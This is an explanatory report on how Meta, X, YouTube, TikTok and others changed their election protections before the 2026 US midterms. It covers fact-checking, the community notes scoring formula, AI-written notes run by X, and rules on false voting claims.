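# Social media platforms' reduced election protections before the 2026 US midterms

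## The charge made in October 2026 and the protections it refers to

The United States held midterm elections on November 3, 2026, for all 435 House seats and about a third of the Senate. Much of the campaign took place on social media. The main platforms in American politics are Facebook, Instagram and Threads, all owned by Meta, along with X (formerly Twitter), YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. After Russian operatives posed as Americans on Facebook and Twitter in 2016, the companies that run these platforms built up election protections. They wrote rules against false statements about voting, labelled disputed posts, opened archives of political ads and hired investigators to look for fake accounts. Meta also paid outside news organisations to check posts for accuracy.

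In October 2026 The Guardian quoted experts who said that the platforms had cut back their efforts to protect voters from manipulative content before the midterms. That month, Democratic lawmakers also warned technology companies of "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*). On October 22 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation, published an assessment that found less professional oversight on the platforms than before.

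Experts raised similar concerns before the 2024 presidential election, when Swenson and Fernando reported in *As social media guardrails fade and AI deepfakes go mainstream* their warnings that the previous election's safeguards were eroding. A year before the October 2026 charge, Gross (2025) interviewed technology experts who expected misinformation to spread more easily before the midterms and blamed both the platforms' lighter moderation and the Trump administration's cuts to cybersecurity work. Critics have now said in two successive election cycles that protections are shrinking, and they are partly referring to the same cuts, so whether the charge is right depends on which year's protections are used as the baseline.

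"Manipulative content" is also a broad term. It covers a post that gives the wrong date for an election, a fabricated video of a candidate, and a true statement repeated by five hundred accounts that one hidden operator controls. A fact-checker can catch the false date and perhaps the video, but has nothing to correct in the true statement. Each kind of content requires different protections, and a company can weaken one protection without changing the others.

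### How a post reaches a voter, and where a platform can step in

Most people do not see posts in the order in which others wrote them. When someone opens Facebook, TikTok or X, software first gathers a large pool of candidate posts, some from accounts that the person follows and others from strangers. A statistical model then estimates how likely this particular person is to like each post, reply to it, share it or watch it to the end. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, roughly like this:

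score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Posts with high scores go to the top of the feed, and the company chooses the weights that determine those scores. In the ranking code that X published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Under such a formula, a false claim about ballots can rise in the feed partly because many people reply to dispute it.

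Removal is a platform's most drastic action against a post. Software scans posts for likely violations, users report others, and either the software or a human reviewer takes the post down. Removal works best when there is an official record to check against. That is why most platforms have a voter-interference rule, which bans false statements about when, where, how or whether a person can vote. A reviewer can look up when polls close in Ohio, but a claim that the other party is planning to steal the election is much harder to rule on, because it is partly a prediction and partly an accusation that nobody can settle quickly.

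Demotion leaves the post up but lowers its score. If a platform halves the score of a post that would have come third in a feed, the post may land in fortieth place, where few people scroll. Lawmakers asked for this kind of measure in October 2026, when they wrote to 25 technology chief executives seeking steps to "reduce the reach, impressions, and discoverability" of false election content that stays online, according to Silverman (2026), in *Briefing*. Nobody loses the right to speak under demotion, but outsiders can hardly observe it. Researchers can see that a post has disappeared or carries a label, while a change to a multiplier inside the ranking system shows only in statistics that the company holds. A platform could therefore stop demoting election falsehoods without anyone outside knowing for months.

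Labels and added context affect the reader and may not change how a platform ranks the post. A label may be a line of text under the post, a screen the reader must click through, a link to a state election office, or a correction. In February 2024, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) urged platforms to label claims of a "rigged" 2020 election as false or remove them, and to direct users to authoritative, nonpartisan information. It also wanted companies to examine whether rampant resharing was doing harm. A platform can slow the resharing of all posts with a prompt or an extra click, without judging whether any of them is true.

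Advertising needs its own rules because a sponsor pays to reach a chosen group of people. The platform can require proof of the sponsor's identity, require a disclosure when AI has altered the images, keep the ad in a public ad library, or refuse political ads altogether. Covert influence networks are groups of accounts that hide who runs them and act together to sway public debate. Investigators look for shared devices, registration details and posting patterns, and close the accounts for deceiving people about who runs them, whether or not the posts are true.

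These measures depend on each other. On Facebook, a fact-checker's rating of "false" used to trigger both a label and a demotion. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in April 2025, three months after announcing the decision, it therefore also removed the trigger for those two protections. A count of the measures a platform officially still has can miss losses of this kind.

### The protections of 2020

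The fullest set of protections dates from the 2020 presidential election. The pandemic had led tens of millions of people to vote by mail, states expected counting to take days, and the companies feared that a candidate would claim victory before the count was finished.

Facebook launched a Voting Information Center in August 2020 and placed it at the top of users' feeds on Facebook and Instagram. It gave registration deadlines, instructions for voting by mail and notices from state election officials. The center was meant to give people accurate information before they saw false claims, and it did not require Facebook to judge individual posts.

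Facebook and Twitter had prepared labels for early claims of victory on election night in 2020. Postal ballots, which many states counted late, leaned Democratic, so a Republican lead at midnight could shrink by morning without any fraud. When Donald Trump claimed to have won in the early hours of November 4, Facebook attached notices that counting was still under way, and Twitter hid several of his posts about the count behind warnings. Twitter later reported labelling about 300,000 posts between October 27 and November 11, or 0.2 per cent of all posts on the American election in that period, and covering 456 of them with a warning screen.

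Political advertising stopped almost entirely. Twitter and TikTok had banned it in 2019. Facebook refused new political ads in the final week of the campaign, reasoning that opponents would have no time to answer them. After the polls closed, both Facebook and Google stopped running election ads. Google lifted its pause in December. Facebook kept most of its pause in place until March 2021, with an exception for Georgia's Senate runoffs.

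The companies also changed how posts spread. Facebook's staff had drawn up emergency "break glass" measures to use if the situation turned dangerous. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that one of them gave more weight in the feed to an internal score for the quality of news publishers, which made large established outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Twitter asked users to add a comment before retweeting a post. Both companies treated these changes as temporary.

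These protections depended on staff. In the industry's usage, a war room is a team of engineers, lawyers, policy staff and investigators who work together in one room or on one call so that they can decide how to handle a fast-moving falsehood in minutes instead of days. According to Time, Meta, then called Facebook, built a 300-person election integrity unit in 2020 and later cut it to about 60. Company officials told the magazine that some former members still helped with election work from their new posts. The leading AI developers have since launched war rooms too. On the day of the 2026 midterms, *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) described them as reviving "an old playbook" for the age of deepfakes, which are realistic audio or video, made or altered with AI, of things that did not happen.

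One weakness of the 2020 baseline is that protections varied between platforms. *The Long Fuse* (2021), a report by the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of American research groups, compared the platforms' written policies. By the end of October 2020, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok had comprehensive policies against attempts to delegitimise the election. YouTube had a comprehensive policy only on voting procedures, and Snapchat had no comprehensive policy in any area examined. Snapchat therefore had little to cut, so a statement that "the platforms" have retreated since 2020 fits Facebook and X much better than Snapchat.

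The other weakness of using 2020 as a benchmark is that it measures the companies' effort and provides little evidence of results. All these protections were in place or had only just lapsed when the belief in a stolen election spread widely enough to bring a crowd to the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Perhaps the belief would have spread further without them, but there is no version of the same election without the protections to compare. The companies also made so many changes at once that it is very hard to attribute any outcome to a particular one.

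### Why the starting year changes the answer

Critics said well before the 2026 campaign that platforms had reduced their election protections since 2020, and that claim is easy to support. In an article on the risks to the 2024 election, Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, listed five reasons to expect worse conditions than in 2020, including that social media companies had "drastically reduced" their moderation of false election claims. If that was true in 2024, much of the reduction between 2020 and 2026 happened more than two years before the midterms. Meta's election unit, for example, is smaller than it was in 2020, but that doesn't show what the company did between the 2024 election and the midterms.

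A comparison with 2020 also leaves out protections introduced since then. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, a group of technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. According to a separate Just Security article, the signatories promised to educate the public about the risks of AI and to support programmes that build resilience against its deceptive use in elections. Google and Meta also required election advertisers to disclose photorealistic content that AI had created or altered, and penalised those who did not. Voters had less need for such disclosure in 2020, because fakes were far less convincing then.

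The 2022 election is the closest comparison because it was also a midterm. Companies tend to make their largest effort for presidential elections, so a midterm will look weaker beside a presidential year even if no policy has changed. In 2022 Meta still paid fact-checkers in the United States, and Twitter's former management ran the platform for nearly the whole campaign, since Elon Musk completed his purchase only on October 27, twelve days before the vote. Yet that year's protections had large gaps. The Star's *Social media platforms brace for US midterm elections mayhem* (2022) described a Facebook search for "election fraud" two weeks before polling day. The top result was an article claiming that workers at a children's museum in Pennsylvania were brainwashing children to accept stolen elections. The second was a link to a site called MAGA Underground, with a story claiming that Democrats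 were plotting to rig the coming vote.

The list of cuts since 2024 is shorter, and platforms have also added some protections. The largest cut is the end of Meta's fact-checking in the United States. The *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a dated list of policy changes from the University of Pittsburgh's Pitt Cyber, records both cuts and additions in 2025. The cuts include Meta's decision in May to remove expired political ads from its ad library and YouTube's decision in September to let back creators it had banned for breaking its rules on elections or COVID-19. The additions include TikTok's announcement in April of Footnotes, which lets users add context to videos, and its new controls for AI-generated content in November.

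The platforms' 2024 protections were not a high standard either. In March 2024, Accountable Tech's *All Major Social Media Platforms Are Failing on Election Preparedness Policies* (2024) gave failing marks to ten platforms, including all seven named at the start. Accountable Tech is a campaign group and graded the companies against its own list of recommended steps, so the marks show how far the platforms fell short of that list but cannot show a decline.

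The loss of Meta's fact-checking reduces protection compared with all three years, and the loss of its election unit reduces it compared with 2020 in particular. The disclosure rule for AI in ads adds protection compared with 2020 and 2022. A critic and a company spokesman can both cite correct facts and still disagree about whether protection has shrunk if one is comparing with 2020 and the other with 2022.

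### The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's assessments of 2024 and 2026

ISD reviewed the same companies before two successive elections. In September 2024, Frances-Wright, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) compared Meta, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok on a set of questions in *US Election Platform Preparedness Comparative Analysis*. The first question was whether the platform removes or downranks false or misleading information on how to take part in an election. *Assessing Platform Preparedness for the 2024 US Election* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview with two of the researchers, lists the six areas the review covered: platform integrity, hate speech and violent extremism, the resources put into the work inside and outside each company, openness to outsiders, political ads, and the handling of media tied to governments.

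The researchers worked from the companies' policies, public commitments and product changes, and did not test whether moderators applied the rules. The longer report, ISD's *US Election Platform Preparedness* (2024), left that to a series of later analyses. This was sensible, but it means that a platform with a strict rule and nobody to enforce it could do well in the grid. A summary of the review, republished by the Social Science Research Council, called the lack of transparency "one of the most alarming throughlines" in all six areas, especially on the details of policies and safety efforts.

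ISD's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) covers Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, and again draws on policies, public commitments and product features. It puts much more weight on AI this time, and describes the 2026 midterms as the first American election in which every major platform has AI built in, from chatbots and image generators to the software that moderates posts. ISD is concerned with tools that the platforms themselves supply and run, whereas people called 2024 the "first AI election" because they feared that outsiders would flood the platforms with deepfakes, as The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalled.

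Its central finding is that disclosure has not kept pace with this change. Some of the AI features appeared only months before the vote. The companies have revealed little about how the features work, how they test them, or how far software has replaced human reviewers. Outside researchers get little or no access, and only at the companies' discretion. ISD contrasts this with the European Union, where the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal right to data. American law has no equivalent and does not require platforms to assess the risks of their own systems, so the companies have little reason to open them to inspection.

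ISD also reports that platforms have scaled back third-party fact-checking and their trust and safety teams, the staff who write and enforce the rules on content, in favour of crowd-sourced and automated systems. The researchers accept that such systems can have real benefits, since they handle far more posts than professionals could. But they object to using them as the main form of oversight in a fast-moving campaign, which they call "an untested proposition".

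That description fits Meta, which began using professional fact-checkers in December 2016 and had not gone through an American general election without them since. It fits X less well, because community notes, the short corrections that users write and rate, were already X's main way of correcting posts during the 2024 presidential campaign. Researchers have had time to study how the notes performed.

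Both assessments find that the platforms disclose too little, and the 2026 findings extend this older complaint to new products. The shift away from professional oversight supports the claim of a reduction more firmly than poor disclosure does, because it is a change in what the companies do. The evidence of this shift is public for fact-checking, since Meta announced its decision. The evidence that software has replaced human reviewers is weaker because, in line with ISD's central finding, the companies have not said how far that replacement has gone.

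## Fact-checkers replaced by notes that users write

Meta's American fact-checking programme could add corrections to misleading posts, and so can the community notes that replaced it. The two systems differ in who must agree before a correction appears and in what the platform then does to the post.

### How a post went through Meta's fact-checking

Meta worked only with organisations certified by independent bodies, chiefly the International Fact-Checking Network. The network belongs to the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, and checks whether applicants are non-partisan and open about their funding and methods. More than 90 organisations worldwide took part in the programme.

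Meta's software put suspect posts in a queue for fact-checkers, using signals such as users' reports, comments from readers who doubted the post, and how fast it was spreading. Fact-checkers picked posts from the queue or added ones they had found themselves. Meta exempted what candidates and office-holders said in their own posts and ads. Fact-checkers could therefore give a Facebook post a rating of "false" if an ordinary user claimed that a county had thrown away ballots, but not if a senator made the same claim.

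The fact-checker then did ordinary reporting, such as telephoning the election office or tracing a photograph to its first appearance, and published an article with the evidence and a rating. "False" meant that a claim had no basis in fact, "altered" meant that someone had manipulated images, audio or video to mislead, and "partly false" meant that a post mixed accurate and inaccurate claims. "Missing context" meant that a post misled people without stating anything untrue, for example by showing a real photograph of discarded ballot envelopes without mentioning that they were empty.

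Meta decided the consequences of each rating. It covered a "false" or "altered" post with a notice that readers had to click through, linked to the fact-checker's article, and sharply reduced the post's reach. A "partly false" post lost less reach, and a post rated "missing context" mainly got a label. Users who tried to share a rated post saw a warning first. Pages that repeatedly published false material lost reach on everything they posted and could lose the right to advertise or earn money.

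Meta's software compared new posts with those that fact-checkers had already rated, and applied the same label and demotion to identical or nearly identical copies on Facebook and Instagram. One fact-checking article could therefore affect many posts, without fact-checkers having to review each copy. This was useful in elections, because people reuse old pictures and videos to support new rumours.

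The programme's main weakness was that it had too few staff. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that professional fact-checkers have limited staff and can assess only a small fraction of what circulates, often after a false claim has already caused harm.

### What Meta ended, and when

Meta used to have a partial remedy for that delay. Its systems could temporarily lower the reach of a post they classified as probably false while a fact-checker's verdict was pending. According to Pitt Cyber, this practice ended in August 2024, before that year's presidential election, so its loss is a reduction only in comparison with 2022 or 2020.

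On January 7, 2025, Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme (Fu, 2025, *Does crowdsourced fact-checking work?*). Meta complained that the fact-checkers were politically biased.

The change applied only to the United States. In September 2026, Meta's guide to the feature, *Community Notes*, listed 16 Latin American countries where the company was beginning tests. People there can sign up to write and rate notes, but Meta does not yet publish the notes and will keep its fact-checkers until it is confident that the new system works. It has announced no change for other countries, including Brazil, which kept its fact-checkers ahead of a general election scheduled for October 2026.

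### How the software chooses a note

X began testing community notes in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch. Users who sign up as contributors rate each proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to X, a note appears publicly if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it helpful. A majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear, so X's engineers built a statistical test for agreement between people who usually disagree.

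The test rests on a formula that predicts how a particular contributor will rate a particular note. In the notation of Goyal and colleagues, it is:

predicted rating = μ + α + β + (γ × δ)

- μ is a baseline, the general level of ratings across the whole system.
- α is the rater term. It is high for people who call most notes helpful and low for people who are hard to please.
- β is the note term, an estimate of the note's quality.
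- γ is the rater's viewpoint and δ is the note's viewpoint. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

Nobody asks contributors which party they support. The software adjusts all these values until the predictions match the recorded ratings as closely as possible. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways get viewpoints of opposite sign. The signs are arbitrary, so a viewpoint of +1 does not stand for either party.

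Whether X shows a note depends mainly on β. X's guide to the algorithm gives a general cut-off of 0.40, with extra rules for special cases. A note also needs enough ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the notes team at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X, put the practical minimum at ten in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

An example with invented ratings shows how the formula separates broad approval from partisan approval. Suppose the baseline is 0.3, every rater is equally generous (α = 0), and the raters fall into two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Notes A and B each receive ten ratings, eight of them "helpful".

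| Invented note | "Helpful" ratings from the +1 camp | "Helpful" ratings from the −1 camp | β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.2 | Hidden |
| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.5 | Shown |

For Note A, the formula has to produce 1 for the +1 camp and 0 for the −1 camp:

0.3 + β + δ = 1

0.3 + β − δ = 0

Adding the two equations gives 0.6 + 2β = 1, so β is 0.2 and δ is 0.5. The formula attributes most of the approval to a shared viewpoint, and the note stays hidden. For Note B, the average rating is 0.8 in both camps, so the right-hand side of both equations is 0.8, which makes δ zero and β 0.5. That β is above the cut-off, so the formula separates two notes that an ordinary vote would have treated alike.

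The full calculation also holds back notes that few people have rated. It subtracts the baseline, the rater term and the viewpoint product from each rating, adds up the results, and divides the total by the number of ratings plus a constant. If that constant is 2 (also invented), Note B scores 5 ÷ 12, or 0.42, and still passes. If only one person from each camp had rated it, and both had called it helpful, it would score 1.4 ÷ 4, or 0.35, and would need more ratings to pass.

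This design has weak points. After removing the effect of viewpoint, the formula gives every rater equal influence over β, including careless raters and people who vote on instruction. It also places new raters near the middle of the viewpoint scale until they have a record, and agreement from the middle counts for a lot. The Columbia Journalism Review described a note that gained helpful status about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later it had lost that status. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other cases of this channel and another urging subscribers to rate notes.

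Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings track the quality of notes once viewpoint is accounted for. They tested this on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 election. On widely seen posts, their version needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the standard model. They had no independent record of which notes were right, so they judged accuracy by how consistent the estimates were.

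### The versions at X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube

The other large platforms have copied the idea with different rules. YouTube began testing its own version in June 2024. When TikTok announced Footnotes, LaForme reported for Poynter that the feature would run alongside the company's existing fact-checking partnerships.

| Platform | Who may write | Does a note lower reach? | Does professional fact-checking continue beside it? |
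|---|---|---|---|
| X | Users with an account older than six months and a verified phone, after a record of rating notes; approved AI writers | No announced demotion | No |
| Meta | Adults in the United States with an account in good standing for more than six months | No | Ended in the United States, continues abroad |
| TikTok | Adults in the United States with an account older than six months and no recent violations | No announced demotion | Yes |
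| YouTube | Invited users with a channel in good standing | No announced demotion | Never had a programme like Meta's |

TikTok and Meta both adopted community notes, but only Meta used them to replace fact-checkers. TikTok added them to its existing fact-checking.

Unlike the fact-checks they replaced, notes carry no penalties under Meta's rules and do not limit who can see a post or how widely people can share it. A user who repeatedly posts falsehoods can therefore collect notes without losing reach. Notes are also slower to appear on copies of a post. Meta's software still looks for identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, but contributors must first agree that the note belongs on the copies.

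Users can add notes to posts by politicians, which fact-checkers could not rate, so a candidate's own false claim can now receive a correction on Facebook. But they cannot add notes to ads, including those from outside political groups, which fact-checkers used to be able to rate.

Meta also notifies some people who shared or commented on a post before its note appeared, which reaches part of the audience that a late correction would otherwise miss. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens, because in September 2026 Meta was still working out how best to share information about the programme. X publishes its notes and ratings, so nearly all the research below concerns X. These findings may not apply to Facebook, where the contributors and posts are different.

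### How many notes appear, and how late

Most proposed notes never reach the public. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the programme, cites a 2025 finding that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never received one that raters judged helpful. In October 2026 the news site Indicator reported that 88 per cent of all notes carried the status "needs more ratings", and that this share had been fairly stable for three years.

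Some of those notes were rightly kept hidden because they were wrong, merely argued with an opinion, or were proposed for accurate posts. But disagreement among raters explains only part of the backlog. Miller and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the notes still waiting for a verdict in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, too few for the formula to reach a result. The supply of volunteers willing to rate notes therefore limits the system at least as much as the supply of notes.

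The same problem appeared just before the last presidential election. Poynter (2024) counted roughly 15,000 notes in the three days before the vote, of which fewer than 6 per cent reached helpful status. Only about 13 per cent of all the notes concerned the election. The most highly rated included notes on whether French has a word for "toes" and on a football star smashing a phone. Contributors choose their own subjects and are not obliged to address election rumours when those matter most, whereas under Meta's old programme an editor could assign a reporter to check a claim about a polling place.

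Notes that do succeed often come too late. In *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), submitted to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, ISD put the median delay between a misleading post and a helpful note at more than 15 hours, and observed that a post gets most of its views and engagement in its first hours. According to the research review, only 13.5 per cent of the notes that eventually succeeded were in place by the time a post had received half the attention it would ever get.

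The delay is long compared with the life of a post, but fact-checkers were slow as well. Zhao and Naaman found that community notes were faster than professional checks, according to a summary by Miller and colleagues. Meta's old system was faster when somebody reposted a picture or video that already had a rating, because software could label the copy without waiting for anyone to vote. For new rumours, ending the programme may have added little delay.

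### What a note does once it appears

Notes that do appear reduce sharing. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tracked engagement with about 40,000 posts on which contributors had proposed notes. For each post that received a visible note, they used similar posts without one to estimate how it would have spread otherwise. Reposts fell by 46 per cent after the note appeared. An earlier study by Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

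These percentages apply only to the period after a note appears, so the delay makes the overall effect much smaller. If a post has already collected three-quarters of its reposts, cutting the remaining quarter by 46 per cent reduces the total by less than an eighth. Slaughter and colleagues' estimate for the whole life of a post is similar, at about 12 per cent fewer reposts. A note would be far more effective if it appeared within the first hour rather than the next morning.

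The notes that pass are also usually accurate. Allen and colleagues examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines in 2024 and judged 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. Vaccines are a contested subject, but contributors can cite a large medical literature on them. They have no comparable source for a rumour from a counting room on election night.

The strongest argument for notes is that people trust them more. In experiments by Drolsbach and colleagues, both Democrats and Republicans trusted a note that explained what was wrong with a post more than a plain warning that it was misleading. A fact-checker's label has little effect on people who believe that fact-checkers favour the other party, as many Republicans did. People with different views must find a note persuasive before anyone else sees it, so a sceptical reader has less reason to dismiss it as one side's opinion.

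The consensus test can keep a bad note off the original post, but it cannot stop people from sharing screenshots of the draft. The Columbia Journalism Review reported on a draft note that wrongly disputed television footage of a "No Kings" protest. Raters never approved the note, and only certain X users could see it, but a screenshot spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the error in a post that he later deleted.

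### Why political corrections often fail to appear

The requirement for agreement is hardest to meet on the posts that matter in an election. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that accurate notes are less likely to gain helpful status on more polarising subjects, such as national elections. *Request a Note* (2025), a statistical study of the button X users press to ask for a note, found that notes on political posts tended to get worse ratings and divide raters more, while the reverse was true of notes on more misleading posts. Requests also drew the most successful note writers towards political posts, where their notes were least likely to appear.

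This happened during the 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, traced a rumour that began when an influencer took screenshots of the Associated Press website while it was updating its vote counts. The rumour was that the changing numbers showed officials were rigging the count against Spencer Pratt, one of the candidates. Elon Musk, who owns X, helped spread it. The Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and fact-checkers quickly published articles. People and AI programs both submitted notes, but none passed the rating process.

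Under the formula, a note that one camp approves and the other rejects ends up like Note A, however good its evidence is. Under Meta's former programme, one of those fact-check articles would have been enough to trigger a label and a demotion on Facebook, whether or not Republican and Democratic readers agreed with it. That was an advantage in partisan disputes, but it also drew complaints, because a small number of professionals could limit a post that millions of people believed.

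X could show more notes by lowering the cut-off. In the invented example, Note A would appear if the cut-off were 0.2 instead of 0.4. But readers in the −1 camp would then see a correction that their own side had rejected, and the notes would start to lose the cross-party trust that sets them apart from ordinary labels. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) gave this dilemma its name. ISD warned the Oversight Board that the program might be unable to both address controversial content and keep broad trust.

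The dilemma is less severe for simple facts about voting. DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several cycles, distinguishes claims about poll closing times, deadlines and identification from stories about something suspicious that has just happened. People in both parties want to know when the polls close, so notes may work reasonably well on the first kind of claim. But most platforms' voter-interference rules already cover such claims, so notes add least there.

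### Notes written by AI, mostly by X itself

Software can produce notes faster than volunteers. In July 2025 X announced that it would accept notes from AI programs, and the first one joined in September. A new program must submit practice notes that pass automatic checks on their links, their tone and whether they stick to the claim in the post. Human contributors still do all the rating.

AI note-writing grew quickly, and in the first three weeks of May 2026 eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes visible on X, according to Indicator. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of the programme, told Indicator that people "clearly value" AI notes, citing their growing number. At the time, the bots appeared to belong to a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

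In October the same site reported that X itself operated most of them. Its briefing, by Silverman, Alexios Mantzarlis and DiResta, drew on code that X had released and on the paper by Miller and colleagues. Six accounts ran on an X program called the Community Writer. In September 2026 they contributed more than 90 per cent of all notes from AI writers and 55 per cent of all notes, whether by AI or people, that raters found helpful.

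Miller and colleagues describe how the program works:

1. X collects posts on which users have asked for a note or have asked its chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. The largest of the resulting feeds holds about 24,000 posts a day.
2. A model estimates which of these posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and drops most of the rest.
3. Two versions of Grok search the web and X for evidence and write drafts. Either can decline if it finds no need for a note or no good source.
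4. Further models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, or whose sources do not match the picture or video in the post.
5. After submission, the program checks the ratings every minute. It can delete a note after as few as three ratings if failure looks likely.

Over four weeks in June 2026, the program wrote about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000 of them. Raters found roughly 3,600 helpful. Those made up 52 per cent of all helpful notes in the period, which implies about 7,000 helpful notes, or 250 a day, across all languages and subjects on the platform.

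X's engineers argue that AI writers have added to the notes that people write. The number of helpful notes produced each day rose by 86 per cent between the start of September 2025 and September 2026. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 42 per cent had notes only from AI, and some of those might otherwise have had none. The program received 22 per cent of all ratings but produced more than half of the helpful notes. It also submitted the first surviving note on 60 per cent of the posts where another writer proposed one too. ISD measured its 15-hour delay when AI writers had only just started, so the typical wait may have shortened since.

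X had presented community notes as a way to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, but Silverman and coauthors conclude that X has reclaimed much of that power. X answers that its program uses the same public interface and obeys the same limits as any outsider's bot, and that users still decide which notes appear. Both points are correct, but few outsiders could afford to produce as many notes as X does, because independent developers have to pay for access to X's posts or to Grok and X's engineers do not. The company's share comes from this volume, since its notes are not markedly better. About 9 per cent of them succeed, roughly the same rate as for other leading bots.

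Control over the drafts gives X influence even when it has no vote, because its models determine which posts get a correction first and which evidence the correction cites. The incentives may also steer notes away from politics. X sets each bot's daily quota by its success rate: a rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20 per cent allows 500. An operator who wants a larger quota therefore has reason to avoid posts on which the camps will disagree. X's own program is built to avoid notes that are likely to fail, and election rumours often produce such notes. The effect on political notes is an inference from the design, and confirming it would require figures on how many election posts the program passes over.

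DiResta had built a bot specifically for the midterms, but it struggled to find sources, which every note needs. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials often answer rumours on Facebook or X, where a bot may be unable to read the reply without paying. The bot therefore often had to wait until a local reporter or a fact-checker had published the same information elsewhere. Human contributors also rely on professionals. Borenstein and colleagues (2025) found that notes on previously documented falsehoods were twice as likely as other notes to cite fact-checking sources. Meta's payments had helped to fund fact-checking in the United States, so ending them may eventually weaken the notes that replaced it.

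## Rules on false election claims and the people and software that enforce them

Fact-checks and community notes add information to a post but leave it online. To remove a post, a platform needs a rule against it and a way to find posts that break that rule. Platforms have had two kinds of rules about false election claims. Meta, X, YouTube and TikTok still have voter-interference rules, which cover false voting instructions. Stolen-election rules ban the claim that fraud decided a past election. Twitter, Meta and YouTube dropped or narrowed theirs between January 2022 and June 2023.

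### Bans on false voting instructions

In a detailed 2020 version of this rule, Facebook (2020) banned misrepresentation of the dates, places and methods of voting, of who could vote, of whether a vote would count and of whether a candidate was running, "even if it comes from a politician". Meta's short summaries of the rule have hardly changed since. In August 2022 Meta (2022) said it acted against "misrepresentations" about when, where and how to vote, and in its 2024 fact sheet it replaced that word with "misinformation". For the midterms, Meta (2026) said it enforced its policies against "inaccurate information about when, where, and how to vote in an election". Users who repeatedly share banned misinformation can lose reach, advertising rights or their accounts, according to the version of Meta's misinformation standard online in August 2026.

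Meta also bans calls to vote illegally, and whether a post breaks that rule depends heavily on context. Around the time of Australia's Indigenous Voice referendum in October 2023, two Facebook users posted the same screenshot of a message from the Australian Electoral Commission. Meta removed both posts as calls for illegal voting, even though the message was official. The Oversight Board (2024) upheld the removals but asked Meta to publish a definition of "illegal voting".

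YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* ban content that aims to mislead voters about the "time, place, means, or eligibility requirements for voting", such as a video telling viewers they can vote by text message. YouTube also bans calls to create long queues to make it harder for others to vote, and false claims that a candidate is too young, dead or not a citizen. It removes videos that break these rules, usually gives a warning for a first offence, and may close a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. In September 2026 Google's head of trust and safety repeated the ban on misleading people about how, when and where to vote, in Richardson (2026), *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*.

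In 2025 TikTok banned misinformation on "how, when, and where to vote or register to vote". The rule was still in force in July 2026, when ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, said it let TikTok remove content that "could mislead voters or interfere with election processes". Guidelines from April 2024 also let TikTok keep unverified election claims, and posts that fact-checkers were still examining, out of the For You feed, where most people watch videos (TikTok, 2024).

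X still has a broad rule but has weakened its enforcement. X's *Civic Integrity* (2025) bans "verifiably false or misleading information about how to participate" in an election, false claims that polling places have closed, and incitement to harass voters or poll workers. In June 2026 X also told users elsewhere on its site that they may not mislead people about "when, where, or how to vote". The previous version of the policy, *Civic integrity policy* (2023), promised to label posts that broke the rule. Sifaoui (2025) compared the two versions in *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online services' terms. She found that the new version dropped the general promise of labels and made community notes the main tool.

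X now applies its label only to "critical escalations", a term its policy does not define. A labeled post appears only on its author's profile. But when a user reports a post under "Civic Integrity", X turns the report into a request for a community note. If someone reports a false election date, X asks volunteers and AI programs to write a correction, which will not reduce the post's reach and may appear only after the polls have closed. X made this change in November 2025, so these protections are weaker than they were even during the 2024 election.

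### Claims that an election was stolen

Before the 2020 vote, Twitter promised to label or remove false claims meant to "undermine public confidence" in an election. According to Pitt Cyber, in January 2022 Twitter stopped acting against claims that the 2020 election was stolen. Twitter explained that it applied the policy only during an election, and Joe Biden had by then been president for a year.

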